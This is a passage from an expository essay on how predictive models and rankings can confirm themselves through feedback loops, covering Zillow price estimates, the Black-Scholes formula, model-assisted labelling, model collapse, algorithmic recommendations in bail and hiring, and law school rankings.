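after n trips round the loop. With a gain of 0.42, an error of $10,000 falls to about $130 after five trips. If the gain were 1, the error would never fade, and above 1 it would grow. (This is the one-number version of Perdomo and colleagues' condition for retraining to settle down.)

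Fu and colleagues give two reasons why errors fade. Each effect they measured is less than one-for-one, so an error shrinks at each step. The algorithm also averages many comparable homes, so an overestimate of one home tends to cancel an underestimate of another. In their simulation, a shock that raised estimates by 20% on average had disappeared from prices after about 60 weeks. Zillow also tends to hide an estimate that is far from the asking price, which would make errors fade faster.

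However, the simulation's sale prices respond only to the estimate, not to the asking price. In the researchers' sales data, a 1% higher asking price went with a 0.939% higher sale price. If the asking price caused all of that increase, buyers in the example would overpay by about $8,000 instead of $1,150, and the gain would be about 0.76. After five trips, about $2,500 of the original error would remain. The asking price probably doesn't cause all of it, because sellers also ask more for homes with advantages that are missing from the data. The error fades in either case, but the simulation may make it fade too quickly.

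The simulated shock also happened only once. An algorithm might have a lasting fault, such as overvaluing homes beside a noisy road, and so add a new error of d on every trip. The total then approaches

d / (1 − g)

If a lasting fault adds a new error of $10,000 each time, the total error levels off at about $17,000 for a gain of 0.42 and $42,000 for a gain of 0.76. A gain below 1 keeps the error from growing without limit, but the loop still makes it larger.

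Fu and colleagues used the start of the COVID-19 pandemic to look for persistence in real prices. They took homes already for sale when the United States declared a national emergency in March 2020, and identified ZIP codes where these sold for unexpectedly high or low prices relative to their asking prices. From May to August, homes listed later had asking prices 4–5% higher in the "high" areas than in the "low" areas. By the end of the year, the gap had shrunk to about 2% and was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

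This fits the simulation, but it isn't conclusive. The gap in the Zestimates themselves was 5.6% in March and April and still 4.0% in November and December. The later figure is too imprecise to rule out either no gap or one as large as at the start. Also, the shock came from buyers' reactions to the pandemic, so the test did not follow an error that began in the algorithm.

### When trust rises with reported accuracy

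Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, reach a more worrying conclusion from a theoretical model. They agree that a mistake about a single home's price gradually fades, but they are concerned about a feedback loop between the accuracy a platform reports and the trust people place in its estimates.

In their model, people weigh an estimate against their own opinion according to how accurate each appears to be:

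α = own error² / (own error² + reported error²)

The platform calculates its reported error by comparing estimates with sale prices, which gives

reported error² = (1 − α)² × (true error² + own error²/6)

The division by 6 accounts for buyers and sellers learning from one another, which removes most of their random disagreement before a sale. The factor (1 − α)² produces the loop. As people rely more on the estimates, sale prices move closer to them, the reported error falls, and people rely on them still more.

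In one of Malik and Manzoor's cases, people's own valuations are typically off by $10,000, and the platform measures an error of about $14,100 before it publishes anything. The formulas give the following sequence.

| Round | Weight on the estimate | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 0% | $14,100 |
| 1 | 33% | $9,400 |
| 2 | 53% | $6,700 |
| 3 | 69% | $4,300 |
| 4 | 84% | $2,200 |
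| 5 | 95% | $700 |

The true error is about $13,500 throughout. Eventually people rely entirely on the estimates and the reported error reaches zero.

This collapse is the only possible end point if the error measured before publication is less than twice people's own error. If it is exactly twice, or $20,000 in this example, the loop can stop when people give the estimate a weight of 50%. The platform then reports an error of $10,000, although the true error is nearly $19,000. A more accurate algorithm can therefore do more harm. By Malik and Manzoor's formulas, sale prices would typically miss a home's value by about $4,100 with no algorithm, $9,600 with the less accurate one and $13,500 with the more accurate one. They define value as the average price a home would fetch if people could sell it many times without seeing an estimate. Prices are as likely to be too low as too high, so the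 market as a whole has no price bubble.

In these formulas, the true error stays almost constant because the errors on similar homes cancel out, but an error that all those homes share doesn't cancel. If buyers lose interest in a whole district, for example, the old estimates there are all too high, and a share α of the error returns in the next round. The loop gain equals the weight people place on the estimates. At full reliance it is 1, and nothing in the data would correct the error because sale prices would contain no independent opinions.

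The two papers differ mainly on whether this weight is fixed. Fu and colleagues measured people's responses during 2019 and held them constant in their simulation, so the gain stayed below 1. Malik and Manzoor let the weight rise as the reported error falls. It keeps rising only if people accept the reported error as accurate and the platform does not correct that error.

Malik and Manzoor's own data only partly support this. As the theory requires, people's reliance on a Zestimate varied with the width of the price range Zillow displayed beside it. But the average reliance was only 15%, so raising a home's estimate by $10,000 raised its expected sale price by $1,500. Earlier surveys they cite put homeowners' valuation errors at 5% to 16%. With those figures and an error of about 7% for the Zestimate, their formula implies a reliance of roughly 35% to 85%. The comparison is crude, because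 the surveys and Zillow measure error differently, but it suggests that people trust the estimates much less than the theory assumes. Malik and Manzoor extend the theory to allow for weaker trust, in which case the reported error is still too low but may not fall to zero. At a reliance of 15%, the feedback makes an estimate's error look 15% smaller than it is.

Malik and Manzoor also point to June 2021, when Zillow updated its algorithm. The average error fell from 4.36% to 3.41%, yet the displayed range widened from 22.7% to 24.7% of a home's value. Zillow may have corrected ranges that were too narrow, or it may have changed how it calculated them. Malik and Manzoor do not treat the wider range as confirmation of their theory.

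### Upward pressure and net benefits

A pricing algorithm's errors may not cancel out, even on average. *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values* (Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues, 2024) describes a market in which underestimates and overestimates both push prices up. If the algorithm undervalues a house by $10,000, informed bidders still pay what it is worth, and the algorithm then raises its estimate of the location's value by $10,000. If it overvalues the house by $10,000, the owner gets the inflated price, and the neighbours conclude that their own homes have gained value too. Each later sale repeats the process, so prices in the paper's simulated city keep rising even without other inflation.

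The result depends on assuming a permanent seller's market in which no house sells below its estimate. Actual sellers seem to meet more resistance. According to the dissertation *Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency in the Housing Market*, owners whose Zestimates were too high asked too much, then cut their asking prices by 2% and took three days longer to sell. They were also more likely to withdraw their homes from sale. Those who sold still got more than owners of similar homes with Zestimates that were too low, so the resistance removed only part of the error from sale prices.

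People may still be better off with the estimates. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, a 2025 study by Runshan Fu and four colleagues, used data on 4,027 homes in Pittsburgh to build an economic model of the market with and without Zestimates. INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025) reports that the estimates raised sellers' profits by 4.36% on average and buyers' surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by 5.94%. Sellers who were surer of their home's value could wait for a buyer who really wanted it. Poorer neighbourhoods gained more than rich ones, even though the estimates were less accurate there, because people there had been more uncertain beforehand.

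The benefits were uneven. When the Zestimate was too low, only 44% of properties produced a higher profit for the seller. Miller notes in *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties' Value Benefitted Market* that the economic model treats the Zestimate as an unbiased signal of value. The study can therefore show that an imperfect estimate helps people, but not whether years of feedback have moved estimates and prices away from value together.

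### An option formula that traders carried with them

Financial markets offer a longer history of prices moving towards a model. An option is the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike, until a certain date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for its value, and Robert C. Merton, the son of the sociologist who named the self-fulfilling prophecy, published a more general derivation. For an option to buy, the price is

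C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here S is the share price, K the strike, r the interest rate and T the time left until the option expires. N(d) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below d, and σ is the share's volatility, or how much its price moves about. Traders can't observe future volatility, but they can work out which value of σ would make the formula match an option's market price. If the formula fits, options on the same share with the same expiry date should all give the same σ, whatever their strikes.

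The sociologist Donald MacKenzie told the formula's history in a 2003 article with Yuval Millo and in his 2006 book *An Engine, Not a Camera*, whose title Mendler-Dünner and colleagues borrowed for their study of Google. At first the formula fit market prices poorly. Mathew Gladstein, whose firm had hired Scholes and Merton as consultants, recalled that on the day the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973, options traded some 30–40% above the formula's prices. Alarmed, he telephoned Scholes. Scholes consulted Merton and replied that the model was right, so Gladstein asked his firm for more money to bet against the market.

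Black sold traders printed sheets of theoretical prices that they could carry onto the trading floor. The traders sold options priced above the formula's value and bought those priced below it, which pushed market prices towards the theoretical ones. By the late 1970s, the two typically differed by only about 2%, and the good fit lasted until 1987.

On 19 October 1987, American share prices fell by more than 20%. The Black-Scholes formula assumes that prices move in small steps, which makes such a day practically impossible. After that day, traders began charging much more for options that pay out in a crash. Suppose a share costs $100, the interest rate is zero and most three-month options imply a volatility of 20%. The right to sell the share at $90 is then worth $0.71 under the formula. If traders charge $2.02 for it, they are pricing it as though volatility were 30%. This pattern, known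 as the volatility skew, persists today.

MacKenzie argues that using the formula helped make option prices fit it, and suggests that using option theory may also have helped end that fit. Before the crash, many pension funds had bought "portfolio insurance", a strategy derived from option theory. It involved selling shares or futures as the market fell. Heavy selling of this kind on 19 October may have deepened the crash, although economists still disagree about how much.

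It is plausible that traders' use of the formula made prices fit it. The timing is right, the traders' buying and selling could clearly have moved prices toward the formula's values, and the fit broke down when traders changed their minds about crashes. But in the same years trading also became cheaper, and it became easier to borrow money and shares, so the real market came closer to the frictionless one that the formula assumes. MacKenzie and Millo count these changes as part of the explanation. Traders on a new exchange might also have become better at pricing options through practice. In 2006 Lyndon Moore and Steve Juh examined options and similar securities traded in Johannesburg in the early twentieth century, and found that investors already had a good intuitive grasp of what determined their value. The option traders and writers Espen Haug and Nassim Taleb go further and argue that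 traders relied on older rules of thumb all along.

There is no comparison group to settle this, because no similar exchange operated without the formula at the same time. Traders also could not have made just any formula accurate by using it. If the sheets had listed twice the sensible price, somebody could have profited by selling options and hedging with shares. Traders' use of the formula probably explains the uniform volatility across strikes better than it explains the general level of prices. The crash of 1929 had shown that shares could collapse in a day, yet for about a decade traders charged little extra for protection against such a collapse, as the formula implied they should.

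### Labels made with the model's help

Unlike house buyers and option traders, people who label data for machine learning usually don't risk losing money if they copy a model's mistake. A label is the answer that a developer treats as correct, such as "toxic" for a comment or "malignant" for a scan. Reviewing a model's suggested label is often quicker than labeling from scratch.

A hypothetical model gives the right yes-or-no answer on 800 of 1,000 comments. Reviewers see its answers and correct only half of its 200 mistakes, so 100 of their labels are wrong. The model matches 900 of the 1,000 labels and scores 90%, although its true accuracy is 80%. A new model that is right 85% of the time, on easy and hard comments alike, would match 765 of the 900 correct labels and only 15 of the 100 wrong ones, for a score of 78%. A developer who relied on these scores would keep the old model even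 though the new one is more accurate.

In 2025 Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara tested this with 410 annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* Some saw suggestions from a language model while they labelled texts that reasonable people might label differently. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggested label. When the researchers used the assisted labels to evaluate language models, the models' measured performance rose significantly. The score therefore partly measured the annotators' agreement with suggestions they had already seen, though this doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse, since the questions had no single right answer.

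Experience only partly protects people from copying a model's mistakes. In a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. When its suggestion was correct, the least experienced readers chose the right category about 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 20% and 46%. The researchers could measure this drop because they knew the right categories independently of the readers' answers. A hospital that used its radiologists' reports as the correct answers would have recorded many of the copied mistakes as successes for the software.

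Developers may not know that a model helped produce their labels. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of the crowd workers they hired to summarise medical abstracts had used a language model to do it. Their sample was small and the task was unusually easy to hand over to a model, so the figure doesn't apply to all paid annotation.

Other developers use a language model instead of people to grade another model. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than human judges did, and that Claude-v1 gave its own answers one about 25 points higher. GPT-3.5 did not score its own answers more favourably, and the researchers considered their data too limited to prove a general bias. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models that were better at recognising their own writing also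 favoured it more strongly in their scores.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that judges also gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for differences in ability. More capable models tended to make more similar mistakes, which makes it harder to find an independent judge among them. Training a model on such grades will make it more like its judge, which will raise its grades even if its answers don't get better.

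### Outputs that return as training data

Models also influence later models through the text and images that people publish with their help. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto studied when this would make a bias in the data grow. In each round of their setup, people contribute m new examples, a model labels another k, and the next model trains on everything collected so far.

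Whether a model increases bias in later data depends largely on whether its outputs resemble random draws from its training data. Suppose 70% of the people cooking in a set of photographs are women, and the cook's gender is unclear in some new photographs. A model that always chooses the likeliest label will label all of these cooks "woman". If people and the model then label equal numbers of such photographs, the share labelled "woman" in the new data will be 85%. A model that chooses "woman" 70% of the time and "man" 30% of the time keeps the share at 70%. However, it is right only 58% of the time, compared with 70% for the first model, so a developer who selects for accuracy will tend to choose the model that increases the bias.

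Taori and Hashimoto call the sampling-like behaviour consistent calibration. If a model's outputs depart from its training data by at most d, the total bias can grow to at most

d × (m + k)/m

The calculation is the same as for the lasting fault in house prices. The loop gain is the model's share of the new data, k/(m + k), and dividing d by one minus that share gives the formula. With a departure d of 2 percentage points, the bias can reach 4 points if half the new labels come from people, and 10 points if only a fifth do. If people contribute no labels, the formula gives no limit. In experiments with image classification, the labelling of roles in pictures, and text generation, models that behaved more like samplers were more stable, which supported the theory.

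The extreme case is known as model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that when they trained each generation of a small language model on the previous generation's output, the text got steadily worse and rare content disappeared early. Keeping 10% of the original human text made the decline much milder. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers rarely discard old data. If each round's output is added to all the earlier data, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the total by round n. In a simple regression problem, round n then adds only 1/n² as much error as the first round did. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded. If new output replaces the old data instead, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

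Collapse is therefore avoidable, and by 2026 developers routinely train models on text that earlier models wrote. This is fairly safe when they can use an objective test to choose what to keep, such as whether a program runs correctly or a proof passes a proof checker. Essays, summaries and moral advice have no such test, so a person or another model has to judge which outputs are good.

The feedback can also affect the text used to test a model. A developer might evaluate a language model by how well it predicts newly published text. If people wrote more of that text with the help of the model's predecessors, it will be easier to predict, and the score will rise even if the model has learned nothing new about how people write on their own. Text from before such models existed avoids this problem, but it gradually goes out of date, and the model may have been trained on it.

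## How a track record becomes authority inside organisations

When a recruiter disagrees with a model's prediction about an applicant, their manager can look up how often the model has been right, but usually nobody has kept such a record for the recruiter. If the manager follows the model, only the model's record grows, which can entrench the model over time.

1. Confirming data give the model good scores, and managers come to trust it.
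2. Following the model becomes the default.
3. Anyone who departs from it has to justify doing so.
4. Fewer people depart from it, which leaves fewer observations that could show it to be wrong.
5. Staff and data for other approaches dwindle.

Researchers have studied these steps in different organisations, often with models that deserved some trust, so the full sequence is inferred from separate pieces of evidence.

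### Scores, trust and defaults

King and Mertens observe that a history of accuracy seems to be a reason to trust a predictor, even when nobody can explain its success. Experiments support this. In 2019 Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach asked people to predict the results of speed dates with a model's help. Participants' trust in the model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed.

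People can also lose trust in a model quickly. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. This aversion to visible mistakes might protect an organisation from an ordinary bad model, but it gives less protection from a model with self-fulfilling predictions, because users see few mistakes.

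Kentucky's bail courts provide a natural experiment for the second step. Judges there already saw a score for each defendant's risk of misconduct before trial. In June 2011, they also began to receive recommendations, but only for defendants whose scores fell below a cut-off (Plausibly Exogenous, *Algorithmic Help*, 2023). *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that a recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Judges had the same predictions as before, so the increase came from telling them what to do with the scores.

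### Who takes the blame

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can cite it as what Albright calls "cover".

 

Unequal blame can lead a manager to follow a model even when she thinks her own candidate is better. Suppose she gives the model's top-ranked candidate a 70% chance of succeeding and her own choice 80%. If a failure brings her one unit of blame when she followed the model and two when she didn't, her expected blame is 0.3 units with the model's candidate and 0.4 with her own, so she follows the model. If her estimates are right, the firm hires the candidate less likely to succeed. Over many such hires, its records will show a respectable 70% success rate for the model's candidates, but not the 80% rate that hers would have had.

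Elections offer a rough test of this explanation, because a visible mistake hurts a judge more just before a vote. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed. This is consistent with judges using the recommendations to protect themselves from blame, but they may simply have wanted to look tough.

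Staff sometimes overrule a model even when they need approval to do so. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused a risk tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's permission. They could still see other information about the family, so they had reason to doubt the score.

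### What happens when people overrule a model

Managers who discourage overrides often have good evidence for doing so. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better rating. Their data from after testing began cover 445 managers and about 91,000 hires.

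The main measure of a hire was how long the person stayed, because turnover was expensive. Among workers who had left, the median stay was 99 days. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, which provided a comparison group. At locations with an average rate of exceptions, the test lengthened job tenure by about 26%. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, the gain was about 9%. Among managers at the same location, a rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 6–7% shorter tenures.

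Hoffman and colleagues had output data for 62,427 workers and found no sign that the managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work better. They also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month, which gave them a few of the outcomes usually missing because of selective labels. Green applicants who were passed over and hired later stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. They stayed only 4% longer than the yellow applicants, and that estimate was imprecise.

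The data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one turned the job down appears to have made an exception. Hoffman and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over many hires and checking groups with plenty of green applicants, but couldn't remove it. They also warn that managers' private knowledge may be more useful in complex jobs.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang reached a similar conclusion about bail in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They estimated how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, then compared the results of each judge's overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance. The remaining 10% did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

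An organisation could reasonably respond by limiting managers' discretion to overrule the model, as Hoffman and colleagues suggest some firms may wish to do. But these exceptions are its main source of evidence about the people the model rates poorly. Suppose that 70% of a firm's red-rated applicants would now succeed, because the job has changed since the test was designed. If managers hire 100 of them a year at random, the firm can estimate that rate to within about 9 percentage points. With 10 such hires the margin is about 28 points, and with none the firm can't estimate the rate. Real exceptions are less informative than random hires, because managers pick the red-rated applicants who impress them.

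This arithmetic shows why fewer exceptions weaken the check on a model. There is less evidence on how much overrides decline as a model's record grows.

### Staff who ignore the model or pretend to follow it

Some models never acquire authority. Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 criminal judges and other legal officials in Pennsylvania about a tool for predicting reoffending. She reports in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that judges routinely ignored the tool's recommendations and called it "useless" and "boring". Some did not know that their courts were supposed to be using it. If nobody acts on a tool's predictions, those predictions can't affect the data later used to validate it.

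Pretending to use a model can lead an organisation to adopt it. *Make way for the algorithms*, a study led by Stella Pachidi, followed the sales department of a large telecoms company for two years as data scientists introduced an algorithm for finding sales opportunities. The account managers preferred to rely on personal contact with customers, so they said they were using the algorithm and carried on as before. The data scientists presented the technology in a favourable light. Each group's behaviour reinforced the other's, and the company fully adopted the approach that the account managers had hoped to avoid.

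Pachidi told Cambridge Judge Business School that people often play along with a new system because they lack time to question it or don't want to seem like bad colleagues. Use of a model therefore may not be evidence of its value. If account managers credited the algorithm with sales they had found through telephone calls, it would gain a good record without having influenced any sales.

Records can be misleading even when no predictive model is involved. Vieira da Cunha and Carugati's *Systems of Transfiguration and the Adoption of IT Under Surveillance* describes 15 months of fieldwork in a sales unit that had adopted a customer database called Siebel. The staff worked in an improvised system that they hid from managers, and used the official one to appear compliant. An analyst who later trained a model on the official records would be using data that staff had entered for the sake of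 appearances.

### How a rival approach disappears

The account managers' way of working lost influence even though nobody had shown that it was worse. Knowledge gained from personal contact is hard to score. An account manager may know that a customer is about to retire and that his successor prefers a competitor, but unless somebody wrote this down at the time, analysts cannot test whether such knowledge predicts sales. After five years, they have thousands of scored predictions from the model but only anecdotes about the account managers' judgement.

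Once a firm has chosen a predictive model, it is hard to build a comparable record for the alternative. To compare the two, the firm would need notes from customer visits, and it may have stopped visiting customers. Hiring different staff and collecting the notes again would take years. A sceptic who asked for the money would have to explain why the firm should spend it on a method with no record, even though the method lacks one partly because the firm chose the model.

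Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, explain why people may not know there was ever a choice. Organisations store what they have learned in routines, such as rules, forms and software, which outlast the people who devised them. New employees are taught the routines but not the history behind them. A recruiter may learn to interview green applicants first and never hear that the firm hasn't tested what would happen if she didn't.

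Bad results may not make an organisation reconsider a model either. Levitt and March note that advocates of a policy tend to interpret its failure as a sign that people haven't pursued it vigorously enough. A model's supporters can blame its poor results on staff who overrode it, then ask for tighter limits on overrides. But new leaders tend to judge their predecessors' results more harshly, so a change of management may give a rival approach another chance.

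Many organisations also lack a clear account of what they did before the model. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, argue that a model needs only to be better than an organisation's current practice. They add that many organisations resist describing that practice because it is often embarrassing. Their standard works well when a model is new, but once everyone has followed the model for years, following it is the current practice, and the comparison can no longer show whether the model is an improvement.

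People may also lose the skills needed to work without the model. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. But if doctors did lose some skill, a later comparison of AI-assisted and unassisted examinations would exaggerate the AI's improvement on their original performance.

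### The competency trap

An organisation can fall into what Levitt and March call a competency trap. It gets good results from an inferior procedure, so it keeps using that procedure and never gains enough experience with a superior one to make it rewarding to use.

Suppose a firm can forecast demand with either of two methods. The table shows the share of forecasts its staff get right in each year of using a method.

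| Year of use | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 60% | 65% | 70% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| New method | 65% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% |

The new method is more accurate than the old one at every level of experience. But the firm has used the old method for years and gets 75% of its forecasts right with it. It tries the new method for a year, gets 65% right, and goes back. If it had kept using the new method, it would have matched the old one's accuracy in the third year and made up for the early shortfall by the end of the fifth. In the sixth year, the new method would have been 15 percentage points more accurate.

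Levitt and March say that such a trap is less likely when the new procedure is much better or when people learn it quickly. If the new method had started at 80%, even a one-year trial would have favoured it. Learning quickly which method to use makes the trap more likely, because a firm that responds promptly to the first year's results gives up on the new method too soon. James March similarly noted in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) that growing competence at existing procedures makes experiments with others less attractive.

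The staff in the table really are better at the old method for now, which distinguishes a competency trap from a self-confirming track record. Suppose instead that 10 of the old method's 75 percentage points of accuracy came from confirming data, perhaps because the firm stocks shops according to its forecasts and customers buy what is on the shelves. Without that effect, the old method would be right only 65% of the time, the same as the new method in its first year, but the trial would still show a ten-point gap. A longer trial would help with the competency trap, but it would remove the advantage from confirming data only if the firm also acted on the new method's forecasts.

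Levitt and March's examples include the standard typewriter keyboard. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this example in 1990, arguing that the evidence for a better keyboard was poor. Such disputes are hard to settle because few people have practised the alternative.

### The dispute over self-fulfilling theories

Management scholars have debated a broader version of this process, in which a theory changes an organisation until it fits the theory. In 2005 Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton argued that economic theories can become self-fulfilling through institutional design, social norms and language. For example, managers who assume that employees are selfish may introduce close monitoring and individual bonuses. If employees then stop doing favours for one another, their behaviour seems to confirm the assumption.

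Felin and Foss (2008), in *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics*, replied that objective reality and human nature limit which theories can become self-fulfilling. In their view, theories shape the world mainly when they are true, or at least truer than the alternatives, and false ones do so only for a time. They point out that economists have taught for decades the assumption that people are perfectly rational and all-knowing, but this has not made anyone omniscient. They think the Black-Scholes formula changed option prices because it captured something real about what options were worth.

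Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton (2009), in *How and Why Theories Matter*, agreed that not every theory can become self-fulfilling and set out the conditions under which one can. People must know the theory and be able to act as it describes, so a theory that assumes people are selfish could become self-fulfilling, but one that assumes they are omniscient could not. Someone must also change working arrangements to fit the theory, and its supporters need the power to make those changes.

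Their most useful example comes from the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Suppose a few firms dominate an industry, but their managers believe the market is highly competitive. Given that belief, it is rational for them to produce as much as firms in a competitive market would. Prices then fall to the cost of producing one more unit, as the managers expected, even though the industry's structure could have supported higher prices. Felin and Foss's test is hard to apply here, because whether the belief is true depends on whether the managers hold it.

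The evidence that economics makes people selfish is weaker. Ferraro and colleagues cite studies in which business students cheated more than others, but also a Swiss study in which business students gave less to needy students from the start of their courses. Selfish people may be more likely to choose the subject. A better example is a study of African-American students at Stanford, who earned higher grades the next term after researchers persuaded them that intelligence can grow.

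In *When do Theories Become Self-fulfilling?*, Marti and Gond (2018) accept that reality sets limits but note that these limits don't explain which of the possible theories succeed. They describe three steps, each affected by two conditions. They use "anomaly" to mean a result that contradicts common expectations but fits the new theory. The last column applies their scheme to a hypothetical hiring score.

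| Step | Helpful conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People experiment with the theory | Devices that make its concepts visible; powerful early backers | The score appears beside each name, and the chief executive supports it |
| The experiment produces anomalies | Others can see the effects; nobody counteracts them | High scorers without degrees do well after extra training |
| Practice changes | Discontent with the old ways; believers who explain the anomalies | Managers tired of high turnover hear that the score found hidden talent |

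Marti and Gond illustrate their scheme with socially responsible investing but don't test it statistically. For predictive models, the most useful condition in the scheme is the absence of counteracting behaviour. If a theory pushes a share price too low, other investors can profit by buying, which moves the price back. A wrongly rejected job applicant has no such remedy within the firm, although a competitor may hire her and benefit from the mistake.

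### How rankings changed law schools

*Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, documents a similar process in American law schools. It draws on well over a hundred interviews with administrators and professors about the annual *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. At the time, 40% of a school's score came from surveys of its reputation, 25% from how selective it was, and the rest from job placement and resources.

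Espeland and Sauder described several ways a law school ranking could help make itself true. Small differences in score could produce noticeable differences in rank. Applicants responded to those differences in rank, so a school that dropped a few places could lose strong students and become less selective. People filling in the reputation survey knew little about most of the schools they rated, and earlier rankings could influence their answers. Some universities also used the rankings when deciding how much money to give their law schools.

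Suppose *U.S. News* mistakenly scores a school 10 points too high. If half of this error passes into the next year's reputation and selectivity scores, it adds 5 points to each. Together they count for 65% of the total, so the next year's total would be 3.25 points too high, a loop gain of about 0.33. By this rough calculation, the error would fade within a few years unless the mistake recurred.

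The schools also changed to suit the formula. Many moved scholarship money from students who needed it to those with high test scores. Some admitted applicants with lower scores to part-time programmes, which the formula did not count at the time, and some gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs that improved their placement figures. These tactics could raise a school's rank without improving its teaching. They also made the schools more alike in what they measured and funded. A school with a different mission, such as training lawyers for poor communities, lowered its rank somewhat by pursuing it.

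In the interviews, administrators described changing their behaviour because of the rankings. This is strong evidence that they did so, but weaker evidence of how much each school's rank changed as a result. Schools also found it difficult to leave the rankings. In November 2022 the law schools at Yale and Harvard announced that they would stop supplying data, and dozens of others followed. *U.S. News* continued to rank them using public information, though it gave reputation less weight.

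### When many organisations share the same system

A competitor can correct a firm's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. Suppose five firms each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, fewer than one in 1,000 good applicants will be rejected by all five. Nearly every good applicant whom one firm rejects will get a job at another, where her success could reveal the first firm's mistake. If the firms all use the same model, they will reject the same 200 in every 1,000 good applicants, and none of the five will see how those applicants would have performed.

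Buying from different suppliers may not restore independence. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Like Goel and colleagues, they found that more capable models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, found a similar pattern in open-ended writing. When they asked 25 models for metaphors about time, most answers compared it to a river or a weaver.

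People who use these models can come up with more similar ideas. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reported in 2025 on an experiment in which participants invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine people working separately with ChatGPT called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Only 6% of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with all of those produced without it. The task was brief and artificial, and duplicate ideas may not matter to a firm that needs only one good one.

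In a 2025 field experiment at Procter & Gamble, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 professionals to develop product ideas. Without AI, research staff leaned towards technical proposals and commercial staff towards commercial ones, but with AI both groups produced a balance of the two. Each person's range widened, while the difference between the departments shrank. This is helpful if the departments had been ignoring each other's concerns, but less so if managers rely on disagreement between departments to expose bad plans.

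The largest body of evidence comes from scientific research. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But AI adoption was also associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists, and work shifted towards areas with plenty of data.

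The study counts many kinds of AI, including older machine-learning methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of everyone using the same few systems. Productive scientists may also have adopted AI sooner, which would make its benefits look larger. Still, the two findings together suggest why a narrowing might continue. A young scientist choosing a method can see that those who use AI have more papers and citations, but has no way to compare that with what would have come from the studies nobody did.

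## How forecasts gain authority in public policy

A government facing an epidemic or a financial crisis usually makes one decision for the whole country, so it has no comparison group, whereas a firm that doubts its hiring model can try another method at one of its branches.

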